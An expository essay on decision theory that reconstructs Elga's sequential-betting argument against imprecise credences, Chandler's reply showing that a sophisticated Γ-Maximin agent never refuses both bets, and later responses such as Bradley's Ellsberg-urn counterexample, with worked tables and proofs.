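# Chandler's reply to Elga's sequential-betting argument against imprecise credences

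## Elga's 2010 argument that rational credences must be sharp

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, measured from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Standard Bayesian theory holds that a rational person's credences are sharp, meaning that she has one exact credence in every proposition she can entertain and a single probability function describes them all. Many philosophers, statisticians and economists think this asks too much. They hold that when evidence is thin, a rational person's opinion can be imprecise, and a set of probability functions describes it better than any one of them. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argued that perfect rationality requires sharp credences, because a person with imprecise ones may turn down two bets that together guarantee her a profit. Jake Chandler replied in *Subjective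 Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* (2014) that at least one well-known rule for choosing with imprecise credences never leads to that result, provided the person can foresee her own later choice.

### Scant evidence and credal sets

Some credences are easy to settle. Mahtani's survey of the field, *Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the example of a standard pack of cards, six of which are red picture cards. Someone who knows only that the pack is shuffled should have a credence of 6/52 that the top card is one of those six. Even slight evidence can clearly support a particular credence. In Elga's example, we should have a credence very near 0.5 that an even number of people were born in 1984.

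Then he describes a stranger on the street who pulls objects out of a bag. The first is a regular tube of toothpaste, the second a live jellyfish, and the third a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Elga asks how confident an onlooker should be that the next object will be another tube of toothpaste. She has no statistics about such bags, and the case has no obvious symmetry that would let her split her confidence evenly. Any exact figure, whether 54% or 18%, looks arbitrary, and a range such as [0.1, 0.8] seems more fitting.

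Even if the onlooker had every computer and statistical tool she could want, but no new evidence, an exact credence would still seem unwarranted. James Joyce, Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and Scott Sturgeon had all held that unspecific evidence can make an exact credence unreasonable. Elga attacks the weaker claim that a perfectly rational agent *may* have imprecise credences. If that claim is false, so is the stronger one. His own position allows two people with the same evidence to have different credences and both be rational, so long as each credence is exact.

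Defenders of imprecision usually represent an agent's beliefs by a credal set, which contains every probability function that her evidence leaves open. Each function assigns exact probabilities, and the agent believes whatever all the functions agree on. If every function gives rain a higher probability than snow, she is more confident of rain. If only some do, the question of whether she is more confident of rain has no answer. A set of functions carries more information than a list of ranges. For a coin of unknown bias, heads and tails may both get the range [0, 1], but those ranges alone do not record that the two probabilities must add up to 1, as they do in every function in the set. For a single proposition H, often only the lowest and highest probabilities in the set, a and b, matter. In the worked numbers here, a is 0.1 and b is 0.8.

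### Five rules for choosing with a credal set

The theory of choice for sharp credences is simple. A rational agent picks an option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the option's possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a bet pays 50 if it rains and costs 4 if it does not. For someone who values money linearly and has a credence of 0.2 in rain, the bet's expected utility is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 4 = 6.8. Declining is worth 0, so she accepts.

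Now suppose that her credence in rain ranges from 0.05 to 0.2. The bet has one expected utility for each function in her credal set, and these range from −1.3 to 6.8. Accepting the bet maximises expected utility on some of these functions and declining it does so on others, so she needs a further rule to decide.

Chandler discusses five decision rules that are common in the literature. In the formulas, E(X) is the expected utility of option X under a probability function p, and "min" and "max" are taken over all functions in the credal set. Each condition must hold for every alternative Y.

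| Rule | Option X is permissible when | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-Maximin | no alternative has a higher worst-case expected utility | min E(X) ≥ min E(Y) for all Y |
| Γ-Maximax | no alternative has a higher best-case expected utility | max E(X) ≥ max E(Y) for all Y |
| E-Admissibility | some one function ranks X at least level with every alternative | there is a p such that, for all Y, E(X) ≥ E(Y) |
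| Maximality | against each alternative, some function or other ranks X at least level | for all Y there is a p such that E(X) ≥ E(Y) |
| Interval Dominance | the best case for X is at least as good as the worst case for each alternative | max E(X) ≥ min E(Y) for all Y |

If the credal set contains only one function, all five rules reduce to maximising expected utility. With larger sets they can allow different options, and Troffaes (2018) proved how they are related in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, first published in 2007. Every option that Γ-Maximax allows is also E-admissible, every E-admissible option passes Maximality, and every option that passes Maximality passes Interval Dominance. Every option that Γ-Maximin allows also passes Maximality, but Γ-Maximin neither implies E-Admissibility nor follows from it.

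A coin example from the same paper shows why. The probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70, and the agent chooses among six gambles, one of which pays 2.35 however the coin lands. Γ-Maximin selects only that gamble, because each of the others has a lower worst-case expected payoff. E-Admissibility excludes it, because at any probability of heads some other gamble has an expected payoff of at least 2.4. Maximality permits it, because Maximality compares options two at a time, and against each other gamble the sure 2.35 has the higher expected payoff at some probability in the range. When there are only two options, E-Admissibility and Maximality always agree.

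E-Admissibility, Maximality and Interval Dominance are permissive rules, which often leave several options open without ranking them. Γ-Maximin and Γ-Maximax usually allow just one.

### Bets A and B

Let H be some proposition, for instance that it will rain tomorrow. Elga imagines offering an agent two bets on it:

- Bet A: she loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 if it is false.
- Bet B: she wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 if it is false.

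He offers her Bet A, then Bet B as soon as she has answered. She knows all this beforehand. She cares only about money, which she values linearly, and her opinion about H doesn't change. She ends up with one of four packages of bets, whose values depend on the probability p of H.

| Package | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value | Range for p from 0.1 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
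| A only | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25p | −5 to 12.5 |
| B only | 15 | −10 | 25p − 10 | −7.5 to 10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent who takes both bets wins 15 on one and loses 10 on the other, for a certain gain of 5. She is not obliged to take both, since an agent almost sure of H would prefer B alone. But an agent who refuses both ends up 5 worse off than if she had accepted both, whether or not H is true.

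An agent with a sharp credence p never rejects both bets. Bet A has a positive expected value for her when 15 − 25p is above 0, which means p is below 3/5. Bet B does when 25p − 10 is above 0, which means p is above 2/5. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions, so at least one bet always has a positive expected value for her. This also follows because the two expected values always sum to 5, so they cannot both be zero or less.

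The reasoning fails for a credal set that spans [0.1, 0.8], an interval Mahtani (2016) works through in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*. Considered alone, Bet A has an expected value of 12.5 under the function with p = 0.1 and −5 under the function with p = 0.8. E-Admissibility requires only one function to favour a choice, so the agent may accept or refuse. The same is true of Bet B, which has an expected value of 10 under p = 0.8 and −7.5 under p = 0.1. She may therefore refuse A on the basis of one function and B on the basis of another, even though no single function in the set favours both refusals.

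The wide interval makes the example vivid, but Elga notes that a suitable pair of bets exists for any imprecise credence. For any two numbers s < t strictly inside the agent's interval, the first bet can have expected value t − p and the second p − s, where p is the probability of the proposition being bet on. Together the bets yield t − s for certain, yet some functions in the set assign a negative expected value to the first bet and others to the second. Bets A and B are the case where s = 0.4 and t = 0.6, with all stakes multiplied by 25.

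It matters a great deal that the agent makes two choices. If Elga let her pick one of the four packages in a single choice, none of the five rules would let her take neither bet, since "both bets" beats "neither" by 5 under every credence function. E-Admissibility would allow only A only (best for p up to 0.4), both bets (best from 0.4 to 0.6) or B only (best from 0.6 upwards). But she never gets to choose from all four packages, because her first decision settles whether she holds Bet A. If she refuses it, her second decision is between "B only" and "neither", and she can no longer get the sure 5. As Chandler points out, the familiar principle that one should never choose an option when a better one is available whatever happens does not apply, because she never chooses between "both" and "neither". She also cannot simply bind herself at the start to a pair of answers. The power to do so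 is often convenient, but rationality cannot demand that an agent have it.

### The premise and its precursors

Elga's main premise, which Chandler later labelled (P), is that any perfectly rational agent in this situation will accept at least one of the bets. He supports it by asking readers to vividly imagine a person who cares only about money, knows exactly which bets she will be offered, will not change her mind about H, and still rejects both. He admits that he has "no additional arguments" for anyone who finds her conduct acceptable. Mahtani thinks he needs none, since refusing both would "just be a stupid thing to do".

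Some of the people who had worked longest on imprecise credences had disagreed well before 2010. Levi, who built his theory of choice around E-Admissibility, considered a similar case in the 1980s and accepted that a rational agent may refuse both bets, provided that the further tests in his theory, which depend on her values, exclude nothing. He thought she has no duty to follow the same probability function in two separate decisions, and that requiring this would impose "an excessive rigidity" on her judgements over time. Teddy Seidenfeld, another theorist of imprecise probability, wrote in 1984 that he was sure "cowards may be rational", using a definition he had heard credited to General George C. Marshall, on which a coward is someone who will take neither side of a bet at odds of 1:2.

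Such cases had been used as an objection before Elga. In 1988 *Economics and Philosophy* ran a discussion about which axiom of expected utility theory, if any, to give up. One candidate was the ordering axiom, which requires an agent to have complete preferences over her options; the other was the independence principle. According to the journal's *Editors' Note*, Seidenfeld wanted to give up ordering, in the way Levi proposed, because he thought that giving up independence leads to incoherent sequences of decisions. In *Orderly Decision Theory*, a comment on Seidenfeld's article, Peter Hammond (1988) opposed weakening the theory at all. He argued against Levi's rule with a problem about sequences of decisions that closely resembles Elga's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*.

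Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, remarks that in Hammond's version, each of the agent's possible first moves can lead to a sequence that no function in her credal set recommends. In Elga's version, accepting Bet A is a safe first move, because some function in the set recommends taking both bets and some function recommends taking only A. Hammond targeted one decision rule, whereas Elga argued that no rule would do, and hence that the imprecise credences themselves are at fault.

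### Elga's elimination of the alternatives

Elga argues that if imprecise credences were rational, there would be an acceptable account of how to act on them. He sorts the candidates into three families and rejects each. He first rejects the permissive rules because they allow the agent to refuse both bets. He made the same claim about Γ-Maximin but withdrew it in 2012. His rejection of the permissive rules rests entirely on the main premise, so it has no force against Levi or anyone else who thinks it rational to refuse both bets.

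Strict rules avoid the double refusal by telling the agent exactly how to bet. Elga's example is the midpoint rule, which has her treat the interval [0.1, 0.8] as if it were a credence of 0.45. Bet A is then worth 3.75 to her and Bet B 1.25, so she takes both. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having an interval. Consider a ticket worth $100 if the stranger's next object is toothpaste and nothing otherwise. Under the midpoint rule she must value it at exactly $45. But if her evidence is too poor to fix a credence of exactly 0.45, it is hard to see how it could fix a price of exactly $45. Sarah Moss discovered another defect, which Elga (2012) acknowledged in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. An agent who follows the rule may bet in a way that matches no sharp credences.

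The complaint about prices is a good objection to the midpoint rule, but not to every rule that usually picks a single option. A follower of Γ-Maximin with the same interval would pay at most $10 for the ticket, its worst-case value. She would issue one only for $80 or more, since in her worst case she expects to pay out that much. At prices between $10 and $80 she would neither buy nor issue a ticket, and this gap reflects the imprecision of her credence.

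Elga says the defender of imprecision needs a rule that forbids refusing both bets but leaves Bet B optional when it is offered alone. He can think of three proposals that do this, which he calls Narrow, Plan and Sequence. He groups them as global rules because they all depend on more than the single bet being offered.

Under Narrow, acting changes the agent's credences. When she refuses Bet A, she discards every probability function on which accepting it had the higher expected value, and her interval shrinks from [0.1, 0.8] to [0.6, 0.8]. Bet B is then worth at least 5 on every remaining function, so she accepts it. But her opinion about H has changed although she has learned nothing about H. Elga gives the example of someone who is unsure about the weather and may rationally put on either a rain poncho or a suede jacket that water would ruin. Narrow would require her to become confident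 of rain if she puts on the poncho, and confident of a dry day if she puts on the jacket. Her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather, so Narrow cannot be right.

Under Plan, an agent who refuses Bet A keeps her credences but forms a plan to accept Bet B, and then carries it out. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and has a highly imprecise credence in rain. In one situation, she has refused Bet A and is now considering Bet B. In another, she is considering Bet B but was never offered Bet A. Under Plan, she must accept Bet B in the first situation but may refuse it in the second. Yet in both situations she has the same beliefs about rain, and she would gain 15 or lose 10 by accepting and neither gain nor lose by refusing. Elga argues that if the two choices are alike in every respect she cares about, rationality cannot make different demands on her.

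One might answer that Sally would be breaking a plan in only one of the situations. Elga replies that either she minds breaking plans, so she does not care only about money and the example has changed, or she does not mind, and it is a mystery why a broken plan should count against her. He finds a bare rule against breaking plans about as plausible as a bare rule against breaking mirrors. Defenders of resolute choice, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, think that a rational agent sometimes has to follow a plan that no longer serves her desires at the time, because people who keep their plans do better by their own standards. Elga mentions their view and refers to published criticism of it, but he does not argue the matter in detail.

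Sequence, which Elga adapts from proposals by Caspar Hare and Brian Weatherson, assesses series of actions as well as single ones. Refusing A is permissible, and so is refusing B, but refusing one after the other is not. As a single act, refusing B is permissible whether or not Sally was offered A. But a perfectly rational agent must also avoid irrational sequences, and refusing B would complete one if she had already refused A, though not if she was never offered it. (The printed article reverses these two situations, an error Elga corrects in the errata.) Like Plan, Sequence therefore requires different things of her in situations that are the same in every way she cares about, so Elga rejects it for the same reason.

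The Sally case is stronger than the main premise because it comes with an argument, though it assumes that only the consequences still open to an agent can bear on what she should do now. If we grant both that assumption and the main premise, and Sally may refuse Bet B when it comes alone, then she may also refuse it after refusing Bet A, so the mistake in a double refusal cannot lie in her second answer. Elga locates it in her imprecise credences, but it could instead lie in her first answer, which she gives while the sure 5 is still available and she knows that Bet B is coming. The comparison of Sally's two situations does not cover that earlier choice, where being offered A with B to follow really does differ from being offered A alone. Elga's elimination covers the rules he could think of in 2010, and in applying them he does not consider an agent who works out what she will do about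 Bet B before she decides about Bet A.

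## Chandler's reply and Elga's concession, 2012 to 2014

In May 2012 Elga posted a list of errata conceding that an agent who looks ahead in this way can follow Γ-Maximin and never refuse both bets. In a footnote to the 2010 article, he had claimed that a theory Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin published in 1982 allows an agent, in many circumstances, to refuse Bet A and then Bet B. On that theory, she sets aside the probability functions she considers unreliable and picks the option with the highest minimum expected utility on the rest.

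Elga wrote that he should have seen the mistake much earlier, since Seidenfeld had raised closely related points with him in a long email correspondence. Sahlin and Weirich independently explained the mistake in *Unsharp sharpness* (2014), a four-page paper defending the rule, which Elga cited as a manuscript. In his errata, Elga describes an agent whose credence in H is maximally imprecise, spanning [0, 1]. She knows that she follows Γ-Maximin and expects to follow it when Bet B comes, even if she departs from it now. If she accepts Bet A, she will also accept Bet B, because that turns a possible loss of 10 into a certain gain of 5. If she refuses Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B and gain nothing. Γ-Maximin therefore requires her to accept Bet A.

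Elga concluded that Γ-Maximin escapes the criticisms in his 2010 article, though he noted that it has other drawbacks, such as sometimes requiring an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. He did not retract his thesis that rational credences must be sharp. But he had argued for it by claiming that every way of acting on imprecise credences fails, so he now needed a separate objection to Γ-Maximin.

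Chandler had been presenting his own reply in Munich, Leuven and Bayreuth since 2011, and published it in volume 79 of *Erkenntnis* in 2014. Elga's concession dealt with a single credal set. Chandler proves the result for every credal set, states what the agent has to know about herself for the proof to work, and shows that the permissive rules fail even when she knows all of it. He also asks why anyone should accept Elga's main premise.

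### The case for (P)

Chandler divides Elga's argument into a descriptive claim and a normative one, and the argument needs both. The descriptive claim is that agents with sharp credences always satisfy (P), while no promising theory of imprecise credences can guarantee it. The normative claim is that (P) is a requirement of rationality. In Chandler's wording, (P) applies whenever the agent is certain from the start that she will have to decide about Bet B, and the probabilities that her credal set gives to H are the same at both choices.

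On the descriptive claim, he objected that Elga argued only against E-Admissibility, which is one of the more permissive rules and so easy to argue against. Even that argument had a gap, because Elga valued Bet A as if it were the only bet on offer, at −10 if H is true. Someone who knows that Bet B is coming should also consider whether she will accept it. If she thinks she is equally likely to accept or reject Bet B after accepting Bet A, then accepting Bet A is worth −2.5 to her if H is true, the average of −10 and 5. A referee worried that requiring agents to consider their own future choices is demanding. Chandler replied that requiring coherent probabilities is also demanding, and that this agent knows about the second choice in advance.

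Elga had supported the normative claim only with an intuition. Chandler wants more support than that because he thinks sharp credences have serious problems too. One comes from an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are yellow or black in an unknown mix. The most common intuition is that a bet on red is better than a bet on yellow, but that a bet on "yellow or black" is better than one on "red or black". An agent with sharp credences cannot have both preferences, because the first requires her to think red more probable than yellow and the second requires the reverse. A follower of Γ-Maximin can have both because she compares bets by their lowest expected values. If each bet pays 100, these are about 33 for red and 0 for yellow, and about 67 for "yellow or black" and 33 for "red or black".

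The other problem concerns complete ignorance. Suppose someone has no idea where a quantity lies between 1 and 2, and expresses this by giving equal probabilities to intervals of equal length. She should be just as ignorant about the quantity's reciprocal, which lies between 0.5 and 1. But her credences commit her to a probability of 2/3 that the reciprocal lies in the lower half of its range. A credal set that contains every possible distribution would not commit her to this.

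Elga cannot derive (P) from Strict Dominance, the principle against choosing an option when another is better whatever happens, because the agent never chooses between "both" and "neither". Chandler adds that such a derivation would have damaged Elga's descriptive claim, since four of the five decision rules satisfy Strict Dominance. If option X strictly dominates option Y, then every function gives X the higher expected utility. Maximality therefore excludes Y, as do the stricter rules E-Admissibility, Γ-Maximin and Γ-Maximax. Only Interval Dominance can permit Y. Suppose that X pays 2 in one state and 4 in another, that Y pays 1 and 3, and that the agent has no idea which state she is in. X is better by 1 in either state, but Interval Dominance permits Y because Y's best case, 3, is higher than X's worst case, 2.

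### Five more conditions

Even someone who finds (P) attractive, Chandler argues, should ask why its two conditions are enough. His weaker principle, (P−), keeps both of them and demands that a rational agent accept at least one bet only if five more things are true:

- At the first choice, she is certain that she will choose rationally at the second.
- At the first choice, she is certain what her own credal set is.
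- At the first choice, she is certain that the probabilities she gives to H will stay the same.
- At the second choice, she remembers whether she accepted Bet A.
- At the first choice, she is certain that she will remember this.

Elga's description of the case covers part of this list, since he stipulates that the agent is sure her opinion about H will not change. He does not mention her confidence in her future rationality or her memory.

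### Γ-Maximin satisfies (P−)

A myopic agent, who judges each bet by itself, refuses both if her interval for H is [0.1, 0.8], because each has a negative expected value in the worst case. A sophisticated agent starts from the second choice and works back, a method known as backward induction. She compares the worst-case expected values of the four packages she could end up with:

| Package | Worst case for [0.1, 0.8] | Worst case for [0.7, 0.9] |
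|---|---|---|
| Both bets | 5 | 5 |
| A only | −5 | −7.5 |
| B only | −7.5 | 7.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The first case is the interval [0.1, 0.8]. She will accept Bet B if she has accepted Bet A, since 5 is better than −5, and refuse it if she has refused Bet A, since 0 is better than −7.5. She can work this out before she answers the first offer, so she knows that accepting Bet A leads to both bets and refusing it leads to neither. She therefore accepts Bet A, then Bet B, and gains 5 for certain.

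A follower of Γ-Maximin with this interval also passes Elga's Sally test, in which the two situations differ only in whether Sally refused Bet A or was never offered it. The follower refuses Bet B in both situations. She accepts it only if she already holds Bet A, and as Mahtani points out, she cares about this difference. Bet B is a risk on its own but guarantees a profit together with Bet A.

Foresight does not always lead her to accept both bets. If her credence is [0.7, 0.9], she will accept Bet B whatever she did about Bet A. Accepting Bet A would give her both bets, worth 5, while refusing it would give her Bet B alone, worth at least 7.5. She therefore refuses Bet A and accepts Bet B, which (P) and (P−) both allow.

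Chandler's general proof covers any credal set whose lowest and highest probabilities for H are a and b. It has two cases, depending on whether a is greater than 2/5.

Suppose first that it is. If she refuses Bet A, "B only" is worth at least 25a − 10, which is more than 0, so she will accept Bet B and cannot end up refusing both.

Now suppose a is at most 2/5, and take a function in her set that gives H probability a. On that function, "B only" is worth 25a − 10, which is at most 0, and "neither" is worth 0. She regards H as independent of her choices, so on that function refusing Bet A is worth a weighted average of these two values, which is also at most 0. The worst-case value of refusing Bet A across her set is therefore at most 0.

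Accepting Bet A is worth at least 5 on every function in her set. Once she has accepted it, she will choose between "both", worth 5, and "A only", worth 15 − 25b at worst. If 15 − 25b is below 5, she knows that she will accept Bet B and get exactly 5. If it is above 5, she knows that she will refuse Bet B, and "A only" is worth more than 5 on every function. If it equals 5, the rule permits either choice, and each is worth at least 5 on every function. In the preprint Chandler treats this tie as if the rule required her to accept Bet B, but the result is the same. Since 5 is more than 0, Γ-Maximin requires her to accept Bet A.

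By the same reasoning, ties aside, she takes only Bet A if b is below 2/5, only Bet B if a is above 3/5, and both bets otherwise. She would choose the same packages under Γ-Maximin if she could pick from all four at once, so in this problem she loses nothing by being unable to bind herself in advance.

### Agents who are wrong about themselves

Chandler does not settle whether Γ-Maximin also satisfies the original (P), but a small change to the example shows that it does not. Suppose an agent with the interval [0.1, 0.8] expects to refuse Bet B whether or not she accepts Bet A. She is wrong, because Γ-Maximin would require her to accept Bet B if she had accepted Bet A. But she thinks that accepting Bet A would leave her with "A only", worth −5 at worst, so she refuses it and secures 0. She then refuses Bet B too, because it is worth −7.5 at worst. She knew about both bets and her opinion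 of H never changed, so she has violated (P). She has not violated (P−), because she was not certain that she would choose rationally.

A mistake about her future opinions can have the same effect. If she wrongly expects her interval to shrink to [0.1, 0.3], she expects to refuse Bet B after accepting Bet A, because "A only" would by then be worth at least 7.5 to her. On her present credences, however, "A only" is worth −5 at worst, so she refuses Bet A. Her interval then stays as it was, and she refuses Bet B too. She would also refuse both if she expected to forget that she had accepted Bet A. Whether she actually remembers makes no difference under Γ-Maximin. The proof relies on her memory only when a is above 2/5, and Bet B then adds a positive expected amount, on every function, to whatever she already holds.

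An agent with a sharp credence is safe from all such mistakes. Let p be her credence in H, and say that she expects to accept Bet B with probability x if she has accepted Bet A and with probability y if she has refused it. The expected value of accepting Bet A exceeds that of refusing it by

15 − 25p + (x − y)(25p − 10).

She would refuse Bet B only if p is at most 2/5, and for any such p this difference is at least 5, whatever x and y are. So a sharp agent who will refuse Bet B has already accepted Bet A. Chandler's preprint includes an anonymous referee's proof that sharp agents satisfy (P).

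This is an advantage of sharp credences, but whether it helps Elga depends on what perfect rationality includes. If a perfectly rational agent always knows her own mind, remembers what she did and rightly trusts herself to choose well, then she meets the five conditions, and Γ-Maximin never lets her refuse both bets. If she can be perfectly rational and still expect to make the second choice badly, she has a sensible reason to refuse Bet A, because she expects to end up with only that bet. Elga's intuition concerned an agent who knows what is coming and turns down a sure profit, and it is much weaker for an agent who doubts that she will collect the profit. Chandler argues only that Elga gave no reason to prefer (P) to (P−), and that without one there is no case against Γ-Maximin; he does not argue that (P−) is true. The self-knowledge in (P−) is a substantial assumption, and Mahtani later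 attacked it.

### The permissive rules violate (P−)

Under E-Admissibility, an agent can know everything about her own beliefs and still be unable to predict what she will do. Take the interval [0.1, 0.8] again. If she has refused Bet A, Bet B is optional, just as when it is offered alone. If she has accepted Bet A, Bet B is still optional, because "A only" beats the sure 5 on the function with p = 0.1 but not on the function with p = 0.8. In either case she may accept or refuse Bet B, so she cannot predict which she will do, even though she is certain that she will choose rationally.

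Suppose that she gives each answer a probability of 1/2. On the function with p = 0.8, accepting Bet A is worth 0, the average of 5 for "both" and −5 for "A only", and refusing it is worth 5, the average of 10 for "B only" and 0 for "neither". E-Admissibility therefore permits her to refuse Bet A. When she is offered Bet B, she may refuse it too, because refusing is better on the function with p = 0.1. She has then refused both bets while meeting every condition of (P−).

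Chandler's own proof uses a more extreme credal set, with one function that gives H a probability of 0 and another that gives it 1. In his preprint, he mistakenly tries to show that refusing Bet A is best on the first function, where his figures are 10 for accepting and −5 for refusing. He needed the function that gives H a probability of 1, where accepting Bet A is worth −2.5 and refusing it is worth 7.5. With that correction, his conclusion stands. It extends to Maximality and Interval Dominance because they permit everything E-Admissibility permits.

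The proof depends on what the agent expects to do about Bet B. If she were sure that she would accept Bet B after accepting Bet A, and refuse it after refusing Bet A, accepting Bet A would be better by 5 on every function and E-Admissibility would require it. But the rule gives her no reason to expect this. Chandler thinks this bears on the dispute among defenders of imprecise credences, because a good argument for (P−) would count against the permissive rules. Levi, who thought that a rational agent may refuse both bets, would have rejected (P−) along with (P).

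### Γ-Maximax and other rules with a single score

Chandler left open whether Γ-Maximax satisfies (P−). Mahtani says foresight works for this rule too, and for Hurwicz's rule, which uses a weighted average of an option's best and worst cases.

To prove the result for Γ-Maximax, suppose that the agent refuses Bet A and then Bet B. She can refuse Bet B only if its highest expected value, 25b − 10, is at most 0. Then b is at most 2/5, so every function in her set gives H a probability of at most 2/5. On all of these functions, "B only" is worth at most 0, so refusing Bet A was worth at most 0. "A only" is worth at least 5 on all of them and "both" is worth exactly 5, so accepting Bet A was worth at least 5. Γ-Maximax therefore required her to accept Bet A, which contradicts the assumption.

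The proof doesn't depend on what she expected to do about Bet B, and it uses only one of Chandler's five added conditions, that she remembers her first answer. If a rational agent can remember what she did a moment ago, Γ-Maximax satisfies (P) itself, and Elga was wrong to say that defenders of imprecise credences "cannot accommodate it at all". But Γ-Maximax is a reckless rule for someone with little evidence. If her credence in H is [0.1, 0.8], she accepts Bet A and then turns down the sure 5 from taking both bets, because "A only" has an expected value of 12.5 on the credence function that makes H least likely.

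Γ-Maximin, Γ-Maximax and Hurwicz's rule all give each package a single score, and a guaranteed sum of money scores its face value. Suppose an agent who follows one of these rules would refuse Bet B after refusing Bet A. If she can predict her own choices, she knows that refusing Bet A will leave her with "neither", which scores 0. Accepting Bet A will leave her with "both" or "A only", whichever scores higher. That score is at least 5, because "both" scores 5, so she accepts Bet A.

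## Later replies and objections, 2014 to 2025

Chandler asked which decision rules keep an agent from refusing both bets, whereas Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, asked how much a theory of choice should demand of a series of decisions. They agree with Chandler that an agent who follows Γ-Maximin and reasons backwards from the second bet will not refuse both. But their main objection is that Elga's argument relies on overly strong principles of rationality. As Bradley later put their view, a theory may permit an agent to take a sure loss but must never oblige her to, where a sure loss means ending up with less, whatever happens, than she could have had.

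This standard sorts the rules differently from Chandler's. A myopic follower of Γ-Maximin with the interval [0.1, 0.8] must refuse both bets, so she fails it. E-Admissibility violates Chandler's (P−) but meets this standard. It obliges an agent who has refused Bet A to refuse Bet B only if every function in her set gives H a probability below 2/5, and in that case it would already have obliged her to accept Bet A. Sophisticated Γ-Maximin meets both standards.

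Anyone who shares Elga's intuition will object that the agent can foresee the loss. When she is offered Bet A, she knows that refusing it may leave her with nothing and that accepting it would rule this out. But accepting it would also rule out holding Bet B alone, which is worth 10 on the function with p = 0.8, twice as much as both bets together. At each choice, no option she rejects is better on every function than the one she takes. Bradley compares this position with Brian Hedden's view that a person can be rational even when she foresees that her choices will add up to a worse result than she could have had. He adds that people who cannot rank two goods face the same problem whenever they choose repeatedly. This answer means giving up Elga's main premise, which a defender of Γ-Maximin can keep, at least for agents who meet Chandler's conditions.

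### Three rules that forbid refusing both bets

Other philosophers kept the premise and looked for new rules. Under the rule Sud (2013) proposes in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, the agent considers which sequences of present and future choices are best according to at least one credence function in her set. If one option is certain to keep her within those sequences and another is not, she must choose the first. She must therefore accept Bet A, because refusing it might lead her to refuse both bets, which is not one of those sequences.

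In Sarah Moss's 2015 theory, an agent with imprecise credences identifies with one credence function in her set and acts on it. She may later identify with another, but this happens rarely, and hardly ever in the moments between two bets. As long as she identifies with the same function, she accepts at least one of the two bets, as anyone with a sharp credence would.

Rinard (2015) holds in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* that an act is determinately permissible only if it is permissible on every function in the set. Refusing Bet A is permissible on some functions but not on others, and the same is true of refusing Bet B, so it is indeterminate whether the agent may refuse either one. Refusing both is impermissible on every function, so it is determinately impermissible.

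Sud's rule doesn't depend on past choices, so its verdict on Bet B is the same whether Sally refused Bet A or was never offered it. But Sud himself shows that the rule fails in longer problems, including some where the agent chooses among three or more bets at a time. It also fails in Hammond's version of the problem, where neither first move is safe.

### Two draws from an urn

Bradley's 2019 counterexample tests these three rules on a different pair of choices. It uses Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone will draw a marble, put it back and draw again. Before either draw, the agent chooses between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV. In the table, q is the probability of drawing blue, which can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

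| Bet | Pays 1 if | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | the first marble is red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | the first marble is blue | q | 0 |
| III | the second marble is not blue | 1 − q | 1/3 |
| IV | the second marble is not red | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In Ellsberg's problem, people commonly prefer I and IV, the bets with known odds. No function in the set favours both choices, since the first requires q to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3, so all three rules fail to justify them. Moss's agent would have to switch functions systematically between the two choices, which Moss rules out. The feature that stops these rules from allowing two refusals in Elga's problem also stops them from allowing I and IV.

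At q = 1/3 exactly, the agent is indifferent in both choices and could pick I and IV. Bradley replies that indifference is not a preference. If bet II paid slightly more, an agent with q = 1/3 would choose it, while a person who prefers known odds would still choose I.

Someone could also deny that the preference is rational. Bradley thinks this would undermine the case for imprecise credences, since their defenders often appeal to that preference.

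Bradley says that both the myopic and the sophisticated forms of Γ-Maximin pass this test, and even make I and IV compulsory. This is true if the agent judges each choice separately by the worst cases in the table. But Chandler's sophisticated agent adds up what she will hold after both choices. Since both marbles come from the same urn, q is the same for each draw. "I and IV" is worth 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 on every function, and "II and III" is worth q + (1 − q), which is also 1. Each of the other two pairs is worth only 2/3 at worst. The sophisticated agent may therefore choose either I and IV or II and III, and she would have to choose II and III if those two bets paid slightly more.

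If the draws came from two urns with unrelated mixes, "II and III" would be worth only 1/3 at worst, and Γ-Maximin would require I and IV. But the credal set would then contain functions with q below 1/3 for one urn and above 1/3 for the other, so the three rival rules would also permit I and IV. The example therefore gives sophisticated Γ-Maximin a smaller advantage than Bradley claims.

### Paying to avoid free information

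In his errata, Elga mentioned that Γ-Maximin sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, independently of H. A bet on the coin wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails, so it has an expected value of 2.5 on every function. Before the agent decides whether to take the bet, someone offers to tell her for free whether the coin and H match. They match if the coin shows heads and H is true, or if it shows tails and H is false.

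Her interval for H is [0.1, 0.8]. If she learns that they match, her interval for heads becomes the same. If she learns that they do not, it becomes her interval for H being false, [0.2, 0.9]. The bet's worst-case value falls to −7.5 in the first case and −5 in the second, so she declines it either way. She can work this out in advance. Hearing the answer is worth 0 to her and not hearing it is worth 2.5, so she would pay up to 2.5 not to hear it.

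An agent with a sharp credence never does this. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence cannot lower her expected utility, because learning the answer lets her pick the best option for each possible answer instead of one option for all of them. For example, with a credence of 0.8 in H, she would accept the bet if she heard that the coin and H match, since it would then be worth 10, and decline it otherwise. The information raises her expected gain from 2.5 to 5.

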